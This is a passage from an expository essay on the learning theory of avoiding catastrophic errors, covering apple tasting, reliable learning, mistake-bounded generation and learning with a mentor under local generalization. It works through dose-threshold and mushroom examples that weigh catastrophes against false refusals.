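The cautious rule guarantees zero catastrophes only while the true rule stays in the version space. Suppose the true threshold is 50, but the laboratory wrongly reports that dose 90 is safe. The learner discards every threshold below 90, including 50. If dose 80 arrives later, the learner calls it safe and causes a catastrophe.

The harmful result contradicts every remaining threshold, so the version space is empty. If the learner refuses every dose from then on, it causes no more catastrophes. But the closure algorithm ignores harmful results, so it will keep labelling doses 51 to 90 safe no matter how many patients they injure. A careless implementation of the cautious rule could be even worse and approve any dose, because when no hypotheses remain, it is trivially true that all of them label the dose safe.

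A wrong report of harm is less dangerous in the dose example. If the laboratory wrongly reports that dose 10 is harmful, the learner discards every threshold of 10 or more, which only makes it more cautious. But when dose 20 then proves safe, the version space is empty again, and a learner that stops for good refuses every safe dose after that.

Leaving the true hypothesis out of the class has a similar effect, as when the learner assumes that only doses above a threshold are harmful, but very low doses are harmful too. But if the labels are correct, a learner that stops permanently when no hypothesis fits causes at most one catastrophe, however wrong its class is. It predicts "safe" only when all its remaining hypotheses do, so one harmful result rules them all out. This limit is useful if the catastrophe is an injury to one patient, but not if a single catastrophe would end everything.

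If the designer knows that at most *M* labels are wrong, the learner can wait until a hypothesis has been contradicted *M* + 1 times before discarding it. It then never discards the true rule, so the limit on catastrophes is zero again. But this allows more false refusals. With 101 thresholds and one possible wrong label, the limit on them rises from 100 to 201.

### Reliable agnostic learning

In *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, Kalai, Kanade and Mansour study what a learner can achieve from random examples when no hypothesis fits them all. Among the hypotheses that never label an unsafe input safe, the benchmark is the one that refuses the fewest safe inputs. With high probability, the learner must find a classifier that labels an unsafe input safe on at most a fraction ε of rounds and has a false refusal rate at most ε above the benchmark's.

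Their method alters the labels and then runs an ordinary agnostic learner. It keeps each "safe" label with probability ½ + ε/4 and otherwise changes it to "unsafe". An input that is always safe now appears safe only slightly more than half the time, so refusing it adds little to the learner's measured error, while accepting an unsafe input adds a full error. Up to a constant, the ordinary learner then minimizes

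$$\text{rate of catastrophes} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \times \text{rate of false refusals}.$$

This again weights one kind of error more heavily than the other. With ε = 0.01, one catastrophe counts as much as 200 false refusals, and the guarantee still allows 10,000 catastrophes in a million rounds. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) gives three practical ways to get a similar effect: giving unsafe examples more weight, dropping some of the safe ones, or saying "safe" only where an ordinary classifier is most confident.

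Kalai and colleagues also let a designer set separate limits on the rates of the two errors. They define a *fully reliable* classifier as one that may answer "unknown" but almost never errs in either direction. Learning one can be computationally easier than ordinary agnostic learning. For rules that take a majority vote among *n* traits, *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (Kanade and Thaler, 2014) gives a fully reliable method that takes about $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The known methods for ordinary agnostic learning of these rules took time exponential in *n*.

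### What if the learner has to produce something?

Refusing is not always possible. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, study a generator that must output a new item, such as a sentence, every round. It then sees one valid example that has not appeared before. The valid items form a language from a known class. The only kind of error is an invalid output, and nobody tells the generator when it makes one.

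For a finite class, the generator starts by giving every language a weight of 1. Each round, it adds up the weights of the languages containing each unseen item and outputs the item with the largest total. After seeing the example, it removes every language that does not contain the example and doubles the weight of any remaining language that does not contain the generator's output.

The total weight never rises, because the generator chose the item whose containing languages had the greatest combined weight. The languages that lack this item therefore weigh no more than those that lack the example, so doubling adds no more weight than removal takes away. Each mistake doubles the true language's weight, which can never exceed the original total, so the number of mistakes is at most log₂ of the number of languages in the class. With 1,000 languages, the generator makes at most 9 mistakes,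 however long it runs.

The last mistake may still come very late. Suppose two languages share a million items. The generator can output shared items while they last, but if the examples use them up too, it must eventually guess, and an adversary can make that guess wrong.

If the generator could decline to output anything, the cautious rule would eliminate even these mistakes. It would output an unseen item that every remaining language contained, and decline if there were none. Each time it declined, the next example would rule out at least one language, so with 1,000 languages it would decline at most 999 times.

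Kleinberg and colleagues also allow some examples to be invalid. The generator then lowers the weight of a language that lacks an example instead of removing it. If *M* examples are invalid, the generator makes at most 2(*M* + log₂|*H*|) mistakes, where |*H*| is the number of languages. With 1,000 languages, five invalid examples raise the limit from 9 mistakes to 29.

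## What if the truth is revealed only after taking the risk?

A cautious learner comes to accept more inputs only by finding out the truth about those it refuses, but often nobody finds out. Raman and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who stays in jail because a model predicts a new crime, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right. In their 1992 paper, Helmbold and colleagues called this kind of feedback *apple tasting*. Apples arrive one at a time, and the learner either bites each apple or throws it away. It finds out whether an apple was good only if it bites.

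The learner makes a mistake if it bites a bad apple (a *bad bite*) or throws away a good one (a false refusal). In the dose example, biting means giving the dose to a patient, so a bad bite is a catastrophe.

### Refusing teaches nothing

A learner that always refuses causes no catastrophes, but it also learns nothing. Starting with some knowledge doesn't change this. A learner that is certain to avoid catastrophes accepts only inputs that are safe under every remaining hypothesis, so the outcomes never rule out a hypothesis. If it starts with the information that dose 20 is safe, it will give doses up to 20 and refuse all higher ones forever.

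Tolerating a small risk hardly helps. Suppose the same unfamiliar dose arrives in each of a million rounds, and the learner has at most a 1 percent chance of ever giving it if it is harmful. The learner has no evidence about whether the dose is safe until it gives the dose to someone. So if the dose is safe, the learner still has at least a 99 percent chance of refusing it all million times.

### Two extreme rules for the doses

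In the dose example, a learner that refuses unless it is certain never gives a dose, because the threshold might be 0. If every dose is safe, it makes a million false refusals in a million rounds.

The opposite rule is to accept unless the input is certainly unsafe. A learner using this rule gives every dose lower than all the doses known to be harmful. It never refuses a safe dose, so all its mistakes are catastrophes. If no dose is safe and the doses arrive in the order 100, 99, 98 and so on, it harms 100 patients. In random order, it harms about 5 on average, and if dose 1 comes first, it harms only one.

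The tradeoff between catastrophes and false refusals is far worse here than when the learner saw every answer. Consider a learner that makes no random choices and may cause at most 9 catastrophes. An adversary presents dose 100 until the learner gives it, declares it harmful, then does the same with dose 99, and so on. The learner gives at most 9 of these doses, so over a million rounds it refuses at most 10 different doses, one of them at least 100,000 times. If that dose is the true threshold, all of those refusals are false. The same argument gives the other values in the last column.

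| Permitted catastrophes | False refusals if the learner sees every answer | False refusals in a million rounds of apple tasting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 12 | at least 500,000 |
| 9 | 2 | at least 100,000 |
| 99 | 1 | at least 10,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

With fewer than 100 permitted catastrophes, the number of false refusals grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A learner could do better if it got warnings from slightly harmful doses before reaching fatal ones, but the apple tasting model includes no such warnings.

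### Tasting at random

Accepting every doubtful input is reckless when there are many possible inputs. With a million finely measured doses, it could harm a million patients. Helmbold and colleagues found a general alternative, which Raman and colleagues restate with a proof. It starts from a learner that would accept at most $M_+$ bad inputs and refuse at most $M_-$ good ones if it saw every answer.

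1. When this base learner says "safe", the new learner gives the dose.
2. When the base learner says "unsafe", the new learner gives the dose anyway with a small probability *p*.
3. The base learner updates only on rounds when the new learner gives the dose.

The base learner's two kinds of error have very different effects. A bad bite reveals itself at once, so these still number at most $M_+$. A wrong refusal remains hidden until a random taste exposes it, which takes 1/*p* opportunities on average. After $M_-$ such discoveries, the base learner never wrongly refuses again. The random tastes themselves number at most *pT* on average, and all of them may be bad. Therefore

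$$\mathbb{E}[\text{bad bites}] \le M_+ + pT, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{false refusals}] \le M_-\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right).$$

Setting *p* to $\sqrt{M_-/T}$ keeps the expected total below $M_+ + 2\sqrt{TM_-}$.

For a million doses, some learner with full feedback causes at most 179 catastrophes and makes at most 2 false refusals. Over a million rounds, the method uses this base learner but gives each dose it refuses with probability 0.0014. On average, the method causes at most 1,593 catastrophes and makes at most 1,412 false refusals. That is much better than a million catastrophes, but about 1,400 of the 1,593 come from deliberately giving patients doses that the base learner considers unsafe.

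The method also removes the cautious rule's guarantee of no catastrophes. For the treatment whose required conditions are an unknown set drawn from 40 traits, the upper limits over a million rounds rise from no catastrophes and 41 false refusals to about 6,400 of each.

### Effective width

Raman and colleagues worked out how fast the expected number of mistakes must grow for any class in the realizable setting, using their lopsided mistake trees, which they call *apple trees*. In an apple tree of width *w* and depth *d*, each path ends once it contains *w* "safe" labels or reaches depth *d*. As in ordinary mistake trees, every path must agree with some hypothesis in the class. The *effective width* of a class is the smallest *w* for which the depth of these trees is bounded.

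A tree of width 1 is a list of inputs in which any input could be the first safe one. For the 100 doses, the longest such list runs from 100 down to 1. Each harmful outcome doesn't reveal whether the next dose is safe, so the accepting rule makes 100 mistakes. In general, that rule never makes more mistakes than the depth of the deepest tree of width 1.

If the effective width is *W* and the deepest tree of that width has depth *D*, some learner with full feedback makes at most *D* bad bites and *W* − 1 false refusals. Adding random tastes gives at most

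$$D + 2\sqrt{(W-1)T}$$

mistakes on average. If *W* is 1, there are no false refusals to discover, so the learner needs no random tastes and the limit doesn't depend on *T*. If *W* is 2 or more, Raman and colleagues prove that every learner can be made to err at least $\tfrac{1}{8}\sqrt{(W-1)T}$ times on average once *T* is large enough. They also show that the effective width is infinite exactly when the Littlestone dimension is. These results leave only three possible growth rates.

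| Class | Effective width | Expected mistakes in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite class, such as the 101 thresholds | 1 | limited by a constant |
| An endless supply of vials with one contaminated | 1 | limited by a constant |
| An endless supply of vials with one clean | 2 | grows like √*T* |
| Thresholds on a continuous scale | infinite | grows like *T* |

With full feedback, growth can only be constant or linear. The Littlestone dimension does not determine which, because it is 1 whether one vial is contaminated or one is clean.

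The constant for a finite class can be enormous. With 40 traits and an unknown list of required conditions, there are about 138 billion combinations of exactly 20 traits, and any one of these might be the only safe one. A learner that accepts unless it is certain of harm could harm a different patient in every round of any realistic run. Random tasting does much better over a million rounds, even though the class has effective width 1.

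### A class with square-root growth

To see where the square root comes from, suppose exactly one species of mushroom in an endless list is edible, and the adversary may present any species any number of times. The list is an apple tree of width 1 and unlimited depth, since each species might be the first edible one. A deeper tree of width 2 would need a second edible species, so the effective width is 2.

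Raman and colleagues give a method for this kind of class that makes no random choices. The learner refuses each species the first *r* times it appears and tastes it the next time. It refuses the edible species at most *r* times before discovering it. Each bad bite uses up *r* + 1 rounds, so there are at most *T*/(*r* + 1) of them. In a million rounds, the choice of *r* gives these limits:

| Refusals before a taste | False refusals | Bad bites |
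|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 90,909 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Setting *r* to √*T* makes the total smallest. If a bad bite is fatal, however, nobody should want the smallest total.

Random choices do not remove the trade-off. Suppose a learner makes at most 10 bad bites on average. The adversary divides the million rounds into 20 blocks and presents a different species in each. If all 20 species are poisonous, the learner tastes in at most 10 blocks on average, so a block picked at random has at least an even chance of going untasted. Now suppose that block's species is the edible one. The learner cannot tell this without tasting, so it still has at least an even chance of refusing all 50,000 mushrooms in the block. Its average number of false refusals is therefore at least 25,000.

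### What do these theorems say about catastrophes?

A limit on total mistakes also limits bad bites. For a class of effective width 1 that contains the true rule, this gives a finite limit on catastrophes that holds for any number of rounds.

The lower limits on total mistakes do not carry over to bad bites alone. Even when a class's total must grow like √*T*, or like *T*, a learner can avoid every bad bite by refusing everything. The limits mean only that no learner can keep both kinds of mistake low.

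A small total number of mistakes also doesn't guarantee a good chance of making none. If a class has only two rules, which disagree about one dose, a learner that gives this dose the first time makes at most one mistake. But that mistake is a catastrophe, and a learner with only a small chance of making it may have to refuse a safe dose in nearly every round. So although the class is as easy as possible when measured by total mistakes, no learner can be both safe and useful on it if one catastrophe would end everything.

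#### When no rule fits

In the agnostic setting, the Littlestone dimension *L* again determines how fast regret grows. Raman and colleagues prove that the best possible worst-case regret lies between $\sqrt{LT/8}$ and $3\sqrt{LT\ln T}$, answering a question that Helmbold and colleagues left open.

Their learner weights the hypotheses as in the full-feedback method, but accepts every input with at least a small probability η. When it sees that a hypothesis was wrong, it divides the penalty by the probability of accepting that input. A mistake on an input with a 1 in 100 chance of being accepted therefore counts 100 times as much, which makes the penalties correct on average even though the learner sees only some of the answers.

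For the 101 thresholds and a million rounds, this method's regret is at most about 6,400, compared with 1,520 under full feedback. The recommended η is about 0.0015, so even if every dose is harmful, the learner will give at least 1,500 doses on average. Over a billion rounds, with η adjusted for the longer run, that average is at least 48,000.

#### Does the learner need to toss coins?

*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proved a conjecture by Raman and colleagues that a learner without random choices could also succeed on every class with a finite effective width. In the realizable setting, the paper's learner makes at most $\sqrt{LT\log T}$ mistakes, ignoring constants, and some classes require that many. Avoiding randomness can therefore raise the limit by a factor of √(log *T*), but it then holds in every run instead of only on average. The limit still covers both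 kinds of mistake together.

### Choosing what to taste first

In the dose example, the learner makes many of its mistakes because the adversary controls the order of the inputs. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) instead studies a learner that sees all *n* inputs at the start and chooses the order itself. The learner must still accept or reject every input, and it sees the answer only when it accepts.

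The learner can give the doses in increasing order until one causes harm, then refuse the rest. It causes at most one catastrophe and never refuses a safe dose. This works even on a continuous scale, where an adversary who picks the order can force mistakes in a constant fraction of rounds. But the learner can't guarantee zero catastrophes unless it refuses every dose, because even the lowest may be harmful.

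Devale and colleagues find four possible growth rates in the realizable setting. Besides the VC dimension, they depend on two other measures:

- The *star number* is the size of the largest set of inputs that might all be unsafe, and in which any single input might be the only safe one. (Its full name is the ∅-centered star number.) For thresholds it is 1, because if the higher of two doses is safe, so is the lower.
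- The *self-directed dimension* is the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case if it chooses the order and sees every answer.

| Expected mistakes on *n* inputs | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limited by a constant | star number and self-directed dimension both finite | thresholds |
| No constant limit, but at most of order log *n* | star number finite, self-directed dimension infinite | a specially constructed class |
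| About √*n*, ignoring logarithms | VC dimension finite, star number infinite | one edible species |
| Proportional to *n* | VC dimension infinite | every labeling possible |

Choosing the order does not help much with the mushrooms, because all the untasted species look equally promising. Devale and colleagues consider 1,000 species with 1,000 mushrooms of each, where at most one species is edible. Any learner makes at least 666 mistakes on average in the worst case, even if it knows the full collection in advance.

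The algorithm for the logarithmic group never refuses a safe input, so its limit on mistakes is also a limit on catastrophes. It first enlarges the class by adding, for every set of hypotheses, a rule that labels an input safe if any hypothesis in the set does. Unless every hypothesis in the enlarged class labels every input unsafe, a theorem from combinatorics guarantees that there is an input that at least 38 percent of them label safe. The learner tastes the input that the most hypotheses label safe. If it turns out to be unsafe, the learner can discard those hypotheses, which are at least 38 percent of the ones remaining. With a star number of 2 and a million inputs, this allows at most 72 catastrophes.

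For classes with an infinite star number, the learner can set aside any hypothesis under which fewer than some cutoff number of the remaining inputs are safe. If such a hypothesis is true, refusing all the remaining inputs causes few false refusals. Among the other hypotheses, some input is safe under enough of them that tasting it is informative. Devale and colleagues bound bad bites and false refusals separately. With their cutoff, both bounds are about √(*n* log *n*) for a class with VC dimension 1. A higher cutoff would lower the bound on bad bites and raise the bound on false refusals.

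Control over the order also helps when no rule is perfect. Regret then depends on the VC dimension instead of the Littlestone dimension, but it still grows at least like √*n* for nontrivial classes.

### Ambiguous predictions

The same three growth rates as in ordinary apple tasting appear in a problem where the learner sees every label. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies learners that predict a set of possible outcomes. For example, physics and a car's design limit where the car can go next, but the driver's choices are unpredictable. A good prediction should include every position the car might reach and no others.

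A prediction counts as correct if it contains the observed outcome and no outcome that the true rule forbids. Missing the observed outcome is an *overconfidence* mistake, and including a forbidden one is an *underconfidence* mistake. Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the best limit on total mistakes is constant, grows like the square root of the number of rounds, or grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A formal translation from apple tasting to this problem preserves the limit, which explains why the two problems have the same growth rates.

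Suppose a machine always runs at some settings and may stall at others. If the learner predicts "runs or stalls" at a setting where the machine always runs, the learner gets no sign that it was too cautious, because running fits the prediction. If the learner predicts "runs" and the machine stalls, the learner discovers its mistake immediately. It therefore sees its overconfident mistakes but may never notice its overcautious ones, just as a learner finds out when it takes a bad bite but not when it wrongly refuses to bite.

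Kosoy shows that a learner can limit its mistakes to |*H*| − 1 for a finite class *H*, and gives an example where that many are unavoidable. As in apple tasting, this limit counts both kinds of error together. A designer who fears a stall more than an unnecessary warning would need to limit overconfidence mistakes separately.

### When the safe choice reveals the answer

In apple tasting, the learner gets the answer only when it accepts, the reverse of the KWIK model, where it gets the answer only when it abstains. Suppose again that no dose is safe and that the doses arrive in the order 100, 99, 98 and so on. The KWIK learner abstains 100 times and causes no catastrophes, while an apple taster that accepts a dose unless it is certain the dose is unsafe causes 100 catastrophes. Both learners rule out one threshold per round, but the KWIK learner does so with a laboratory test and the apple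 taster does so by giving a patient an unsafe dose.

Other models let the learner ask for an answer separately from its decision. Helmbold's *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* examines the trade-off between the number of mistakes and the number of label requests. If requests are safe, a learner that makes enough of them can avoid the risks that are unavoidable in apple tasting. But somebody must be able to answer without first trying the dangerous action. If no laboratory can reliably test a new drug, requesting the label may just transfer the risk to the first volunteer.

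## When does asking a mentor make a learner as safe as the mentor?

A learner that asks its mentor what to do on every round and copies the answer is exactly as safe as the mentor but of little use because the mentor still makes every decision. Plaut and colleagues study whether a learner can stay almost as safe while asking on a shrinking share of rounds.

In the model, each input is a list of *n* numbers, such as the size, density and position of a spot on an X-ray. In each round, the learner either asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action, or chooses an action alone and gets no feedback. The mentor follows a fixed policy, so the same input always gets the same answer. The risks may change from round to round, and an adversary may choose them.

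The learner's *added risk*, or additive regret, is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round minus the learner's, summed over all rounds. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the learner's chance of ever causing a catastrophe is at most its expected added risk. The aim is for the added risk to be subconstant and the number of queries sublinear, so that both the added risk and the share of rounds with a query go to zero as the horizon *T* grows.

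### Why a mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any learner with sublinear queries can fail badly even if its mentor never causes a catastrophe. Their proof needs no clever adversary, since the inputs are independent uniform draws from the numbers between 0 and 1, there are only two actions, and the risks never change. The learner can fail because the mentor might be following any of a vast number of policies.

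The construction divides the interval into *f* equal sections, and a fair coin toss decides which action is right in each. The right action is safe. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section, but its risk rises with slope *L* to a peak of *L*/(2*f*) in the middle, for an average risk of *L*/(4*f*). Because both actions are harmless at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without a jump in risk. This allows the coin tosses to be independent, so asking in one section gives no information about the others.

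A learner that makes *Q* queries finds out the right action in at most *Q* sections. If *f* is much larger than *Q*, the learner has to guess in nearly all of them and is wrong about half the time. Its added risk is then roughly

$$\frac{T}{2} \times \frac{L}{4f} = \frac{LT}{8f}.$$

The number of sections must also be much smaller than *T*, or the wrong guesses will add too little risk. With *f* = *T* and *L* = 1, for example, the added risk is 1/8, so the learner has an 88 percent chance of survival. Plaut and colleagues choose *f* = √(*QT*), which lies between *Q* and *T*. With 100 queries in a million rounds, that gives 10,000 sections, an added risk of about 12, and a survival chance of about 4 in a million.

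In general, the worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to

$$L\sqrt{\frac{T}{Q+1}},$$

where *Q* is now the largest expected number of queries. This has no upper limit if the queries are sublinear. In the worst case, the learner's chance of survival goes to zero while the mentor survives for certain, so the difference between them goes to 1. To keep the regret bounded, the learner would have to ask on a constant fraction of rounds forever.

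### Local generalization

The construction limits how fast the risk can rise. Plaut and colleagues call the general form of this limit *local generalization*. It requires some constant *L* such that, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′ and every round *t*,

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Here $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for *x*, $\mu_t(x, y)$ is the chance that action *y* avoids catastrophe on input *x*, and ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the straight-line distance between the inputs. Both terms on the left concern the current input, *x*, but the first uses the mentor's action for *x* and the second uses the mentor's action for a similar input, *x*′.

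Suppose a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and the learner then sees a 3.1 mm spot that is otherwise identical. If *L* is 0.01 per millimeter, ignoring the new spot is at most 0.001 riskier than whatever the doctor would have done. The doctor might have ordered a biopsy, so ignoring the spot may be wrong, but it cannot add much risk.

For doses on a continuous scale, the assumption rules out a sudden jump in risk. If a mentor gives every dose up to 0.5, and any higher dose is certain to kill, no finite *L* satisfies the assumption. The assumption holds if exceeding the threshold by 0.01 adds at most 0.01*L* to the chance of death, and withholding a dose is harmless.

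A more familiar assumption is that each action's risk changes with the input at a rate of at most *L*. If the mentor always chooses the safest action, this assumption implies local generalization with constant 2*L*. The mentor's action for *x*′ is at least as safe at *x*′ as the mentor's action for *x*, and moving between the two inputs changes the risk of either action by at most *L* times the distance between them.

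Local generalization alone does not make the learner as safe as the mentor, because the 10,000-section example satisfies it. The class of mentor policies must also be limited. Plaut and colleagues show that limiting the class alone is not enough either, using a class of VC dimension 2 and uniform inputs, the mildest kind of smoothed inputs.

In their example, the mentor takes action 1 in one section of the interval and action 0 everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's action is fatal. Suppose again that there are 10,000 sections and the learner may ask 100 times in a million rounds. It has at most a 1 percent chance of asking in the special section, although about 100 inputs will land there. If it takes action 0 wherever it has not asked, the first input in the special section is fatal. If it ever tries action 1 in a section where it has not asked, that section is almost certainly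 the wrong one. Its chance of survival is therefore about 1 percent, and goes to zero as the horizon grows.

### How does the learner decide when to ask?

The positive result combines a limited policy class with local generalization. The algorithm keeps a finite list of candidate policies and adjusts their weights by a standard method called Hedge, which resembles the weighted learner for the agnostic setting. It also stores some of the mentor's answers. For two actions, each round works like this:

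1. With a small probability *p*, the learner asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. It selects a policy and notes the action that this policy recommends. If it did not ask in step 1, it selects the policy at random, in proportion to the weights.
3. It searches the stored inputs for one where the mentor took the recommended action. If there is none within a distance *r* of the current input, it asks the mentor (unless it has already done so this round) and stores the answer.
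4. If there is one, and the learner has not asked, it takes the recommended action.

The search in step 3 has to match the action as well as the input. When the recommendation is to ignore a spot, the learner can go ahead if it finds a nearby spot that the doctor also ignored, but not if it finds only spots that the doctor biopsied, however similar they look.

The random queries in step 1 are necessary because the learner can still make mistakes on familiar inputs. Suppose the mentor gives doses up to 0.5 and the learner has stored a dose of 0.4999. A policy with a slightly higher threshold recommends giving 0.50005, and the learner considers the stored dose close enough to act without asking. Without random queries, it might repeat this error indefinitely. An apple taster also uses random trials to expose hidden errors, but it has to take the risk itself to get an answer, while a random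 query here takes only the mentor's time.

Plaut and colleagues prove their guarantee under either of two conditions, which are also the ones that make ordinary online learning possible.

- The policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension. The inputs may then be fully adversarial.
- The class has a finite VC dimension *d*, and the inputs are smoothed.

Each condition lets a finite list of policies replace an infinite class. With smoothed inputs, there is a list of at most $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ policies such that every policy in the class disagrees with some policy on the list on at most a fraction ε of inputs under the uniform distribution. The smoothing limit σ then keeps the chance that the two policies disagree to at most ε/σ, whatever distribution the adversary chooses. With a finite Littlestone dimension *d*, a list of at most $(eT/d)^d$ policies includes a perfect match for every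 policy in the class on any sequence of *T* inputs.

### Many mistakes, each with little risk

A *mistake* here means taking a different action from the mentor, whether or not that action causes a catastrophe. The proof separately bounds the number of mistakes and the added risk of each one, then multiplies the two bounds.

Plaut and colleagues bound the number of mistakes using a result by Matteo Russo and colleagues on Hedge with random queries. If the list contains *N* policies, the learner makes on average at most about (ln *N*)/*p*² more mistakes than the best of them. Setting *p* = 1/√(ε*T*) makes this bound ε*T* ln *N*. If we ignore logarithms and constants, the learner makes about ε*T* mistakes.

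The risk of each mistake is at most *Lr*. The learner acts alone only if the mentor took the same action for an input within distance *r*, so local generalization applies directly. The algorithm sets *r* to $\varepsilon^{1/n}$, where *n* is the number of numbers that describe an input. Choosing $\varepsilon = T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$ then gives

$$\underbrace{T^{1/(2n+1)}}_{\text{mistakes}} \times \underbrace{T^{-2/(2n+1)}}_{\text{risk per mistake}} = \underbrace{T^{-1/(2n+1)}}_{\text{total added risk}}.$$

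The learner asks at random about *pT* = $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ times. It also asks about unfamiliar inputs, but far less often in the long run. When the recommended action was right, any two of these inputs with the same action must be more than *r* apart, so a bounded region can hold only about 1/*rⁿ* = 1/ε of them. The limit on mistakes already bounds the number of queries where the recommended action was wrong.

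The table ignores constants and logarithms, and its last three columns are for a million rounds.

| Input dimension *n* | Added risk grows like | Queries grow like | Mistakes | Added risk | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{-1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | 100 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | $T^{-1/5}$ | $T^{9/10}$ | 16 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | $T^{-1/21}$ | $T^{41/42}$ | 2 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

The limit on mistakes grows forever, yet the expected harm from them vanishes. To see this with the constants included, take thresholds on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, uniform inputs, *L* = 1 and a perfectly safe mentor. The formulas in the proof then give these limits:

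| | A million rounds | A billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mistakes | 1,400 | 18,500 |
| Added risk per mistake | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Total added risk | 0.14 | 0.019 |
| Share of rounds with a query | 13% | 3.5% |

The halving algorithm makes at most 6 mistakes on the 101 dose thresholds, but any of them may be fatal. The learner with a mentor, by contrast, may depart from the mentor's advice 18,500 times, but it still has at least a 98 percent chance of causing no catastrophe.

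A mistake bound is therefore the wrong test of this learner's safety. The learner takes a wrong action only on inputs close to ones where the mentor took that same action. This protects the patients only to the extent that closeness limits danger, which is an assumption.

#### What if the horizon is unknown?

The settings for *p* and *r* depend on *T*, so the learner must know *T* in advance. Plaut and colleagues say that the standard "doubling trick" removes this requirement. The learner plays a block of rounds, then restarts with a block twice as long, and so on, choosing *p* and *r* to suit the length of each block.

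But such a learner's total added risk can't go to zero as the run continues, because each new block can only add to it. The total can still have a finite limit. If *n* is 1 and the first block has a million rounds, the bounds for successive blocks are 0.01, 0.0079, 0.0063 and so on, again ignoring constants and logarithms. They add up to about 0.05 over an endless run, even though mistakes never stop. A longer first block lowers this total but requires more queries early on. With *n* = 10 and the same first block, the bounds add up to about 16, so they guarantee nothing.

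### Thresholds without smoothed inputs

Thresholds on a continuous scale have infinite Littlestone dimension, so the main theorem covers them only if the inputs are smoothed. Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for policies that switch between actions only a limited number of times along a one-dimensional scale, and it works against a fully adversarial sequence of inputs.

The learner divides the scale into *g* equal buckets. It asks the mentor about the first input in each bucket and copies that answer for later inputs in the same bucket. Once it has used a bucket *T*/*g* times, it splits the bucket in half and asks again in any half that contains no earlier query.

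Only a bucket that contains the threshold can produce mistakes, and the risk of each one is at most *L* times the length of the bucket. Every split halves this risk, so the total added risk is at most

$$\frac{T}{g} \times \frac{L}{g}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \cdots\right) = \frac{2LT}{g^2}.$$

With *L* = 1, a million rounds and 20,000 starting buckets, the learner's added risk is at most 0.005, and the learner asks the mentor at most 100,000 times. These limits hold in every run because the algorithm makes no random choices.

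The adversary that keeps presenting midpoints can still make the learner err repeatedly, but only by choosing doses ever closer to the threshold, where an error carries almost no risk. A KWIK learner has no finite limit on abstentions for this class, because its answers must be exactly right. A learner that is allowed to be slightly unsafe near the threshold needs far less help.

The example also shows that some classes are learnable with a mentor and local generalization even though ordinary online learning fails on them. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether every class with finite VC dimension is learnable this way when the inputs are fully adversarial.

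### How much help does a high-dimensional problem need?

Plaut and colleagues conclude that any policy class that is learnable without catastrophic risk is also learnable with it if the learner can ask for help. Given local generalization, this fairly describes which classes have a vanishing guarantee, but not how much time learning requires. The usual regret bounds in online learning grow like √*T* regardless of the number of input features, while the exponents in the guarantee with a mentor worsen with each added dimension.

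Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of rounds with a query is the square root of the total added risk. When the added risk is 1 percent, the learner asks on about 10 percent of rounds, whatever the dimension *n*. Reaching that level requires a horizon of $100^{2n+1}$ rounds, which is a million for *n* = 1, ten billion for *n* = 2, and 10⁴² for *n* = 10. With 1,000 numbers per input, as in a very small image, the learner would ask on more than 99 percent of rounds even with a horizon of a billion.

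Choosing ε differently can't fix this. For the added risk to vanish, ε must shrink faster than $T^{-n/(n+1)}$, and for the queries to be sublinear, it must shrink more slowly than 1/*T*. When *n* is 1, ε can lie anywhere between $T^{-1/2}$ and $T^{-1}$, but when *n* is 10, it has to lie between $T^{-0.91}$ and $T^{-1}$.

The limit on queries about unfamiliar inputs also grows with the size of the input space. It is proportional to the *n*th power of the largest distance between any two inputs, where *n* is the number of dimensions. Doubling that distance doubles this part of the limit in one dimension and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten.

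These are upper limits for one algorithm. Plaut and colleagues do not prove that every learner needs this many queries for a class that meets their conditions. A better algorithm might need fewer queries, and real inputs may be easier than the worst case. For example, medical images contain thousands of pixels but look alike, so new images may fall close to old ones more often than the formula assumes. I think this is the best hope for using the approach in practice, but the theorem does not establish it.

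Computing time is another obstacle. The algorithm must go through its whole list of policies, and with VC dimension 10 and ε = 0.0001, the upper bound on the list's size is about 10⁵⁶. Plaut and colleagues are optimistic that known methods from smoothed online learning could replace the list with a few calls to an optimization routine each round.

### What does the mentor have to be like?

A useful guarantee requires a mentor who is safe, consistent and always available. A doctor who would order a biopsy of a spot in the morning but ignores the same spot when tired in the evening does not have a fixed policy. Two doctors who share the job and disagree also lack a fixed policy, unless the input records which of them is on duty.

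The mentor's workload can be heavy even in the easiest case. For thresholds and a million rounds, the limit was about 130,000 queries. At one a minute, a doctor would need about 2,200 hours to answer them, which is more than a year of full-time work. The learner would still make 87 percent of the decisions without asking.

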